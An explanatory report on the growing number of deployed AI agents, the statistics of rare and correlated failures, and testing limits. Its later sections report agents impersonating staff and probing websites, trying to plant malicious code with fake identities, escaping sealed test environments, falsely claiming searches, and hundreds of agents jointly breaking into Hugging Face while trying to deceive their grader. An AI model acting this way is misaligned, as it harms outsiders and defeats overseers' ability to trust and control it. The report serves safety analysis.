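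Even 22 is a growth rate for completed work, not for running copies. If a new model needs half as many tokens for a task, each copy finishes in half the time, so the owner gets twice as much done with the same number of copies. Prices can also fall because a seller accepts a smaller profit margin, but each task then takes as much chip time as before.

The 13-fold fall also applies only to users who stay at the same level of performance, and many move to better models instead. The chips that could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro could run only 30 to 60 million on Claude Fable 5, according to Stewart. An owner who switches to a model that needs more computing power per agent can therefore end up running fewer agents, even after adding hardware.

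Newer agents also use more tokens per task. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, OpenAI trained its 2024 model o1 to write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, which made it far more capable. People give agents longer jobs, too. OpenAI reports that by May 2026 about 70 per cent of users in its data had requested work that would take a person more than an hour.

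Longer jobs need longer contexts, which can cancel out years of hardware growth. Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6 with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, so recovering a 40-fold loss would take three years. The actual loss is smaller for agents, because most of the text they process is cached. The number of agents running on the best models probably grows about as fast as the hardware, three- to fivefold a year, and the number running on cheap models could grow much faster.

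### How many agents have people counted?

Few organisations publish counts of running agents, and those that do mostly count their own. OpenAI has given the most detail. It measures the work of agents in its research organisation in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of continuous work by an agent. Before June 2026, these agents worked fewer total hours than the people in the organisation. By mid-August, there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a later figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5.

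At eight hours each, 5.7 agent-workdays are about 46 hours, or about two agents running day and night for each researcher. In June, OpenAI had described staff who ran more than 60 agent-hours a day as its heaviest 1 per cent. The number running at one moment can be much higher than the average. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen. In the August figures, OpenAI counted both the agents people started and the sub-agents those agents started.

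Spending on tokens has risen faster than agent-hours. The median researcher used a little over $600 worth of tokens a day in mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that this had reached $2,400 by October, and $23,000 at the 90th percentile. In early October, Epoch AI calculated that this spending was doubling roughly every month. Between August and October, the median researcher's spending quadrupled, while agent-hours did not quite double. The comparison is rough because the spending figure is a median and the hours figure is an average, but spending appears to overstate growth in the number of agents, perhaps because each agent now uses more tokens or a more expensive model.

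Anthropic reportedly had roughly 30,000 agents running at any one time on its main internal platform in September 2026. This figure is harder to check than OpenAI's figures but more directly relevant, because it counts agents running at the same time instead of adding up their hours.

OpenAI ran the largest group of agents known to have worked on a single problem. In September 2026 the company announced that 10,000 agents had together solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days, according to Understanding AI. That total may include agents that stopped early, so fewer may have been running at any one time. The chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents, and 10,000 is about 0.03 per cent of the low end of that range. One team can already assemble 10,000 agents for one task without new hardware.

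Nobody has counted the copies running worldwide, but token traffic allows a rough estimate. Epoch AI cites a figure of about 5 billion tokens a second across all providers, including the text that models read, from the technology newsletter Exponential View. If models read 8 to 25 tokens for each one they write, they write about 190 to 560 million tokens a second. If each copy writes 35 tokens a second, 5 to 16 million copies are writing at once. The estimate leaves out copies that are waiting for a tool or a person, and it depends heavily on the assumed average speed. Traffic has been growing about tenfold a year, doubling about every three and a half months.

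### What limits the growth

Li derived the forecast of the agent population from the limited supply of high-bandwidth memory. This limit is easy to overlook because common estimates of a chip's performance consider only its arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for agents, argues that both can be underused because the chip has run out of room to store caches. Moving the caches of waiting copies to disk helps, but a copy that is writing needs its cache in fast memory.

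Data centres also need electricity. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to the state of New York, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, its electricity capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, down from threefold a year before that. Its computing power could still more than triple each year if chip efficiency keeps improving as fast as it did from 2023 to 2025.

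Paying for the hardware may become harder sooner. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to use savings or outside finance to expand further.

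Leading developers have so far grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating AI hardware at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, a 20 per cent share becomes 80 per cent within five years. They could then grow only about as fast as chip production. For the quadrupling to continue, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending each year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

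Weak demand could also hold the number down, and Stewart calls it an open question whether anyone will want as many agents as the chips of 2027 could run. In 2026, though, demand exceeded the supply of chips. The tenfold annual growth in traffic far exceeds the 3.4-fold growth that Epoch AI estimates for supply, and the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30 per cent by May. Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at busy hours. A quota limits how much a customer can run, but the developer sets it to ration chips and can raise it as soon as more arrive, so overseers can't rely on the shortage to keep the number of copies manageable.

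### Speed and ability

More copies don't make the work proportionally better, or even proportionally faster. Suppose one agent doing the invoice check spends nine hours reading invoices and one hour reconciling the results. Sub-agents can share the reading, but the reconciling has to wait until the reading is finished. Ten sub-agents reduce the total to just under two hours and a thousand to a little over one, but no number can reduce it below one hour. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

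Extra copies can help with difficult problems by making more attempts. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. If each has a one in a million chance, a hundred attempts have only a one in ten thousand chance. Someone also has to recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones.

Naam argues that extra agents add little on harder problems, and he thinks the gains may even stop. He compares the measured gains with those assumed in studies of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. At a hundred agents, the measured gains are far below the assumed ones. He also makes the comparison at a billion agents, but the "measured" figure there is an extrapolation. In a July 2026 report, Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that even with millions of automated researchers,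 progress may depend on how well they can divide, coordinate and recombine their work, which models of rapid AI progress usually leave out.

An experiment by researchers from NTT Research and Harvard suggests that adding agents can make results worse. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian trade-press report, describes the test. Each agent saw part of a national flag and guessed the country. The agents then exchanged guesses, either directly or through a managing system, until at least 85 per cent of them agreed for three rounds in a row or they ran out of steps. Groups of sixteen did best. Smaller groups didn't gather enough evidence, and larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses.

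The number sixteen probably has little meaning outside the flag game, which requires agreement. A lot of real work can be done without it. For example, the bookkeeping agent's ten sub-agents can each check a different supplier without exchanging messages, and a hundred could do the same. The result is more relevant to groups that have to reach a joint decision.

OpenAI's mathematical result is the best evidence on the other side. Understanding AI suggests that large groups may be a new way to turn computing power into better performance, as longer reasoning was in 2024. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says the company now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to send messages. Experiments with models that never had such training may therefore underestimate what groups can do. But a single success by 10,000 agents doesn't show how much their number contributed. A useful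 comparison would give one or ten agents the same total computing power and more time. If they also solved the problem, the main benefit of the extra agents would be speed.

Naam's argument offers limited reassurance about oversight, because agents that discover nothing can still do damage and still need checking. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. OpenAI's agents complete about 35 per cent of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A researcher who assigns ten such tasks can expect six or seven to fail, and may have to check all ten to find out which.

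Agents can also create work for outsiders even when they achieve nothing. In October 2026, during an outside company's evaluation of AI systems, agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. They obtained no private data, but Epoch AI published an incident report covering three events.

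## How scale turns a rare failure into a frequent one

Agents probed Epoch AI's website only a few times, but the number of agents is growing. The expected number of such incidents depends on how often a task goes wrong and how many tasks agents run.

### The arithmetic

Let p be the probability that one task ends in a particular failure, such as an agent deleting a ledger nobody asked it to touch, and let n be the number of tasks. Then:

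expected failures = n × p

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The second formula holds because each task avoids the failure with probability 1 − p, so n independent tasks all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a million, the results are:

| Tasks a day | Expected failures a day | Chance of at least one that day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
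| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

If a failure occurs once in every million tasks, a firm running 10,000 tasks a day would have one such failure every hundred days on average, while a developer running ten million would have ten a day. Ten million is a modest volume, since people send ChatGPT billions of messages a day. At the same rate per message, each billion messages would produce 1,000 failures.

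The two formulas are nearly equal only when n × p is well below 1, though *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats them as equal in its example of a million queries a day. In that example, there is one failure a day on average, but 37 per cent of days have none and others have several. If failures are not independent, which is likely when every copy has the same weights, the average stays the same but the failures bunch together on fewer days.

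Token traffic has been growing about tenfold a year. If the number of tasks grows at that rate, the probability of failure per task, p, has to fall tenfold a year to keep the number of failures level.

### What a clean test can establish

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test tasks and sees no failure. The true p could still be above zero, because a model with a small p will often pass 10,000 tests by luck. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

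(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 clean tests, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is therefore 3 in 10,000, which at ten million tasks a day means up to 3,000 failures a day. The developer would need 3 million clean tests to bring the bound down to ten a day. The 10,000 tests can't rule out 3,000 failures a day, but that doesn't mean so many are likely.

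Each failure during testing increases the number of runs needed to show that a system rarely fails. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers the testing of systems trained by trial and error, calculates how many runs it takes to show with 90 per cent confidence that a system fails less than 5 per cent of the time. It takes 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many clean tests a regulator should demand before allowing a release. In its example, the regulator thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay. If a safe model would fail half as often as an unsafe one, the regulator needs 915 clean tests when the unsafe model fails once in 100 tasks, and 92,097 when it fails once in 10,000. According to the paper, the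 first number is achievable with existing practice and the second is not. For a failure rate of one in a million, the same calculation gives 9.2 million tests.

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that the tests are independent and resemble the work the model will do after release. Published results often can't support that assumption. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited developers' reports and found one OpenAI result that came from repeated attempts at a single task, and an Anthropic result that counted tasks, with the model given thirty attempts at each. If a developer reports a failure rate of 0 per cent without the number of tests, nobody can calculate a bound.

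Models can also often recognise when they are being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running more tests of the same kind narrows the bound on its failure rate without making that bound more relevant to ordinary use.

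Many evaluations also take only one answer to each prompt, although a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Angell and colleagues gave five small models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around their safety training. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. The model Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but rewording the question to ask how to spread such beliefs "most potently" raised the chance to 19 per cent.

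The 3/n bound applies only to a failure that the testers know to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Such estimates are based on the idea that if many kinds of failure have turned up only once, there are probably more to come. On records of coding agents at work, this bound held throughout 3,000 sessions in 97 per cent of trials. It still relies on an AI judge to notice each failure and decide whether it is a new kind.

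### Forecasting failures that the tests did not produce

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mainly from Anthropic, tried to predict failures from tests in which none occurred. They start from the fact that a query the model answers safely today may still produce a bad answer one time in ten thousand. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. The method has four steps:

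1. Take a set of test queries, say 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability of each. This can mean sampling many answers or, more cheaply, calculating the probability that the model gives one specific bad answer.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, predicts that for many distributions these points lie close to a straight line.
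4. Extend the line to a share of one in n, where n is the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

The result is the elicitation probability expected for the riskiest of the n queries. As an invented example of what the straight line implies, suppose that the riskiest 1 in 100 test queries have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01 per cent and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 0.1 per cent.

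| Share of queries | Elicitation probability | −ln p | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 9.2 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.9 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 5.2 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 3.9 | forecast |

Each step down the table multiplies −ln p by 0.75. No test query produced the bad answer more than about once in a thousand tries, but the developer should expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to include a query that produces it about once in fifty tries. Jones and colleagues forecast the chance of at least one failure across the deployment using the earlier formula with a separate probability for each query, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

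The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. Of these forecasts, 72 per cent came within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the remaining 28 per cent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The errors were small in absolute terms because most of the probabilities were tiny. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, so they overstated the risk more often than they understated it.

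The paper gives the method's range as up to three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 tests to ten million tasks spans four, and Jones and colleagues didn't check the method over ranges that large because of the cost. Most of their experiments also measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model could word the same instructions in many other ways.

Angell and colleagues have since found a way to do the first step with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how much less likely it was under the original. Their estimates for 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 reworded requests predicted the worst cases in the other 70 per cent well. The technique requires access to the model's weights, and they tried it only on small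 models answering single questions.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) report a less favourable result in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They applied the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one example, they used 250 prompts to predict the worst of another 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They explain that the method fails when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. The line then describes only the ordinary inputs, so fitting it more carefully does not help. Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst cases follow the line. In a game where the model had to protect a password, this reduced the squared forecast error about sixtyfold.

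Conclusions drawn from a few extreme values are generally fragile. Zhou (2026) found in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* that adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to change how its most toxic outputs were distributed, but the difference shrank thirtyfold when the number of prompts rose from 2,000 to 30,000. Even the smaller sample contained a hundred extreme values, ten times as many as Jones and colleagues use to fit their line. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that some existing methods often return zero for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, while others tend to overestimate them. They worked with models of one to four layers, far smaller than any commercial system.

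Williams and colleagues avoid extrapolation by using OpenAI's own traffic. They take real conversations with an older model, have the new model write the next reply, and count the failures. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. At ten million conversations a day, a developer expecting 170 cases a day would have had 3,520. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

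### 122 runs with the safeguards off

Some failures are common enough to observe without forecasting. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Incident Report* on a cybersecurity evaluation. AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet.

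| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but concluded that several cases had come close to causing it.

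The rate of ten runs in 122, or 8.2 per cent, obviously doesn't apply to ordinary use, where it would mean 820,000 incidents a day across ten million tasks. AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Some prompts also contained errors that led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, although agents went outside the task's scope in some correctly configured runs too. An estimate for ordinary use would require data on how often customers' agents face a comparable task with comparable freedom, which AISI doesn't have.

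The 8 per cent rate is uncertain even for these conditions. The plausible range would be roughly 4 to 15 per cent if the runs had been independent, but they weren't, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent. The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence, since no failures in 44 runs is still consistent with a failure rate of almost 7 per cent.

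The result does show that current agents can attack and deceive outsiders without being told to, and that under permissive conditions this can happen within about a hundred attempts. It is therefore relevant to anyone who gives capable agents hard tasks, open internet access and no filters.

Anthropic's review of its own cyber evaluations found a much lower rate, about one incident in 47,000 runs. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), the company examined 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment and broken into a real organisation's systems. A random check of 10,000 of those runs would have had an 80 per cent chance of missing all three. The rate depends on the test environment as well as the model. The agents could get out only where someone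 had misconfigured the environment, so correcting the configuration would lower the rate without any change to the model.

### Why the failure rate changes

In the formula n × p, p can change as n grows, because the average failure rate depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose that 99.9 per cent of tasks have a one in ten million chance of failing and the other 0.1 per cent, the risky ones, have a one in a thousand chance. The average is then about 1.1 in a million, or 11 failures a day at ten million tasks a day. If the risky share rises to 0.3 per cent because customers find new uses for the model, the same model doing the same number of tasks will fail 31 times a day.

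Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical category of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Part of the variation came from OpenAI's own changes, such as new system prompts. Attackers also adapt once they find a wording that works. Longer tasks raise p too, because an agent that takes a thousand actions has about ten times as many chances to go wrong as one that takes a hundred.

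Growth can also lower p. A developer with more customers has more money for safeguards and more reason to use them. When it fixes a fault in the model or adds a filter, it can update every copy it runs the same day. Nobody has published a long enough record of failure rates and volumes to show whether p falls as fast as n rises.

Another objection is that most failures do little damage. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by query volume and recalculates the result under three definitions of failure. The strictest covers only harmful answers, while the broadest also includes gibberish and answers the model should have refused to give. A count of failures means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses. If one failure in a thousand causes serious harm, ten failures a day amount to one serious case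 every hundred days. For failures such as a wrong ledger entry, the useful comparison is with the errors people would make on the same ten million tasks, and people may well make more. That comparison is less reassuring where a single failure could be catastrophic, because the chance of at least one failure then matters more than the average number.

### Deployment as a test

A large deployment also produces evidence that no test of practical size could. A fault that appears once in ten million tasks has a 0.1 per cent chance of showing up in 10,000 tests, but it should appear about once a day in a service that handles ten million tasks a day. If the service ran for a day with no failures, the 3/n upper bound on p would be 3 in ten million, a thousand times lower than after 10,000 tests with no failures.

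However, the failures in this test affect real users. A staged release reduces the damage. If a developer sends 1 per cent of its ten million daily tasks to a new model, a fault with a rate of one in 100,000 will cause about one failure on the first day instead of a hundred. There is a 63 per cent chance that the fault occurs at least once that day, which would give the developer a chance to find it. For a fault with a rate of one in ten million, the chance of an occurrence is only 1 per cent, so a staged release doesn't help much with the rarest failures.

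A failure will also go unfound unless it leaves a trace that someone recognises. A user may not notice that the model never did the search it claimed to have done, and a detector that checks ten million tasks for ten failures will raise many false alarms. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations, the lowest rate they expected to detect. At ten million conversations a day, a failure just below that rate would occur almost 300 times a day.

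## Why copies of one model fail together and can act together

An average of 300 failures a day can mean roughly 300 every day, or none for weeks and then several thousand in one afternoon. The pattern depends on what the running copies have in common.

### What copies share

Two copies of a model have the same weights, and therefore the same training and the same gaps in it. If one company runs both, they usually also start from the same system prompt, use the same tools and depend on the same servers. Their contexts differ, because each copy has its own task, files and earlier steps. Even copies with identical contexts can write different answers, because the model gives every possible next token a probability and the server draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the server draws an unlikely token.

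Suppose the bookkeeping company's model tends to misread credit notes from one popular invoicing program, which prints them without a minus sign. Three of the ten suppliers use that program. The three sub-agents checking those suppliers each enter a debt that doesn't exist, without ever having exchanged a message, and the other seven make no mistake. If the system prompt wrongly told every copy that the folder contained only invoices, all ten sub-agents would be at risk. Unlike that prompt error, which would stay within one company, a fault in the weights can affect every company that uses the model.

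### The same average with larger swings

The effect of a shared cause on the number of failures depends on ρ, the correlation between the failures of any two tasks. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail or succeed together. With n tasks that each fail with probability p:

variance of the number of failures = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Each task contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of tasks adds ρp(1 − p). The number of pairs grows with the square of n, so in a large deployment even a weak correlation accounts for most of the variance.

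With 10,000 tasks a day and a failure probability of one in a thousand, the mean is 10 failures a day whatever ρ is. If the tasks are independent, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 3. If ρ is 0.01, the term in square brackets is about 101 and the standard deviation is about 32. Even a correlation of 0.01 means that once one task has failed, any other given task has a 1.1 per cent chance of failing instead of 0.1 per cent.

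A standard deviation of 32 doesn't determine what a bad day looks like. Two quite different patterns both have a mean of 10 and a correlation of about 0.01:

| | Independent failures | Shared fault one day in 11 | Shared fault one day in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 32 | 32 |
| Failures on an ordinary day | about 10 | 0 | about 9 |
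| Failures on a bad day | – | about 110 | about 1,010 |
| Enough to cover 99% of days | 18 | 123 | 17 |

A deployer might keep a reserve large enough to compensate customers on 99 per cent of days. In the last column, that reserve would cover 17 failures, slightly fewer than it would if failures were independent. But about once in three years, a thousand failures happen on one day, and a year of records might not include such a day.

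Insurers normally rely on their customers' losses occurring at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms, each running 10,000 of these tasks a day. If failures are independent, it expects 1,000 failures a day with a standard deviation of 32, or about 3 per cent of the mean. If all the firms use the same model and the correlation of 0.01 holds across them, the standard deviation is about 3,160, or three times the mean. A single firm's standard deviation is also about three times its mean, so adding 99 customers hasn't spread the risk. Average daily claims are the same in both cases, but the insurer has to hold far more capital when the firms share a model.

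Emergency response has the same difficulty. If undoing a failure takes an hour, two people can easily deal with ten a day. If 1,010 failures happened in one day, the same two people would need 63 working days to undo them, even if nothing else went wrong.

The value 0.01 is only an illustration. Nobody seems to have published a measured ρ for the failures of deployed agents. But there is a good deal of evidence on how often models make the same mistakes.

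### How similar the errors are

The strongest correlations come from an experiment in which copies answered the same question. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weights models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate, and measured each error in orders of magnitude. Across the questions, the errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for two different models.

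The factor in the variance formula also gives the number of independent answers that a group of copies is worth:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Thirty answers from copies of one model are worth 1.1 independent answers, and thirty answers as correlated as those of different models are worth 1.65. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced error by a median of 1.7 per cent compared with a single copy. If the copies' errors on each question had been independent and averaged zero, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent.

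The copies differed independently on each question, so their differences cancelled out in the average, leaving the model's typical error on that question. Raising the temperature makes the copies differ more, but it changed a group's error by only about 1 per cent. Shared instructions also mattered. Some runs used a different version of the prompt, and in six of the models the differences between runs accounted for up to 11 per cent of the variation in errors.

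Using 0.906 in the variance formula for a real deployment would be wrong, because copies at work mostly do different tasks. Two copies make the same mistake only if their tasks are alike in the relevant way, so the correlation probably rises when many customers want the same thing at once, for example in the week before a tax deadline. The experiment also used small models, and a single copy got within about a factor of three of the right answer on only 12 to 34 per cent of the questions.

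The result is less extreme in programming. Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote, hoping that no fault appears in most of them. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tried this with programs written by twelve models for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 per cent. That was 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and it fell below 30 per cent when one model wrote all the versions. Changing the programming language or the prompt helped much less than changing the model.

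Human programmers don't fail independently either. In a well-known experiment cited by Nogueira and colleagues, Knight and Leveson found that separate teams often write programs that fail on the same inputs, partly because they read an unclear specification in the same way. The fair comparison for a thousand copies is therefore a thousand people who share some blind spots, though people seem to share fewer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The figure for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1.

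Before language models were in wide use, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, which they called algorithmic monoculture. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) focused on the people being judged, who may be rejected by every decision-maker, which they called outcome homogenization. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested both concerns on current models. On a leaderboard of 71 models answering questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies, which suggests that models' errors may become more similar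 as the models improve.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms rank applicants independently, only 0.3 per cent get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20 per cent got none. If all the firms used one model and the same job description, the figure would be 75 per cent, because they would all pick the same quarter. Kim and colleagues also mention Peng and Garg's argument that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who get several offers can choose among them and the firms still hire about the same number of people.

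*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), a test of everyday calculations, reports lower correlations between pairs of models' results, from about 0.38 to 0.65. It measures whether each answer was right, not how far off it was, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others. Across the studies, different models share many of their errors, and in those that compare copies of one model with a mixture of different models, the copies share more.

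This weakens the common safeguard of having a second copy check the first one's work. If the bookkeeping model misreads a certain kind of credit note, a second copy is likely to approve the false entry. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes one way to reduce the overlap, in which a model translates a programming task into two different formal languages so that software can compare the results. This lowered the rate of shared errors between the two translations from 25 to 22 per cent on one set of tasks and from 10 to 6 per cent on another.

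### The attack on Hugging Face

The copies make all of these errors without any contact with each other. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI did communicate, and several hundred of them together attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The main accounts are OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

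On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do, and had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. About 95 per cent of the agents later involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

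Many agents had been given a task that couldn't be done. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The impossible tasks were a shared cause in the statistical sense, because they left hundreds of agents with the same weights stuck in the same way at the same time.

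Late on 8 July, one agent left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They took names, divided up work and kept shared tools. One agent had a much larger budget than most and became a coordinator, sending hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator.

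Most of this effort went into deceiving the software that would mark the agents' tasks. The agents had quickly found a way to produce the right answers without doing the exercise, but they wrongly assumed that the marking software would read their records and disqualify them. OpenAI's software didn't check how an agent had obtained its answer, so submitting it would have been enough. The assumption came from a published paper about the test, which the agents had read. It spread through the message board, and about a thousand agents worked together for days without correcting it.

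Agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought it might hold information about the marking. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way in and posted it. Within hours, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent, and around 700 joined in total. They gained control of parts of Hugging Face's live systems, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Many stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

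OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think most were trying to find out how the marking worked. Their evidence is a sample of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An AI system classified the written reasoning of about 60 as mainly about the marking and of about 30 as mainly about solutions or other agents' records. The investigators didn't have time to check those labels carefully.

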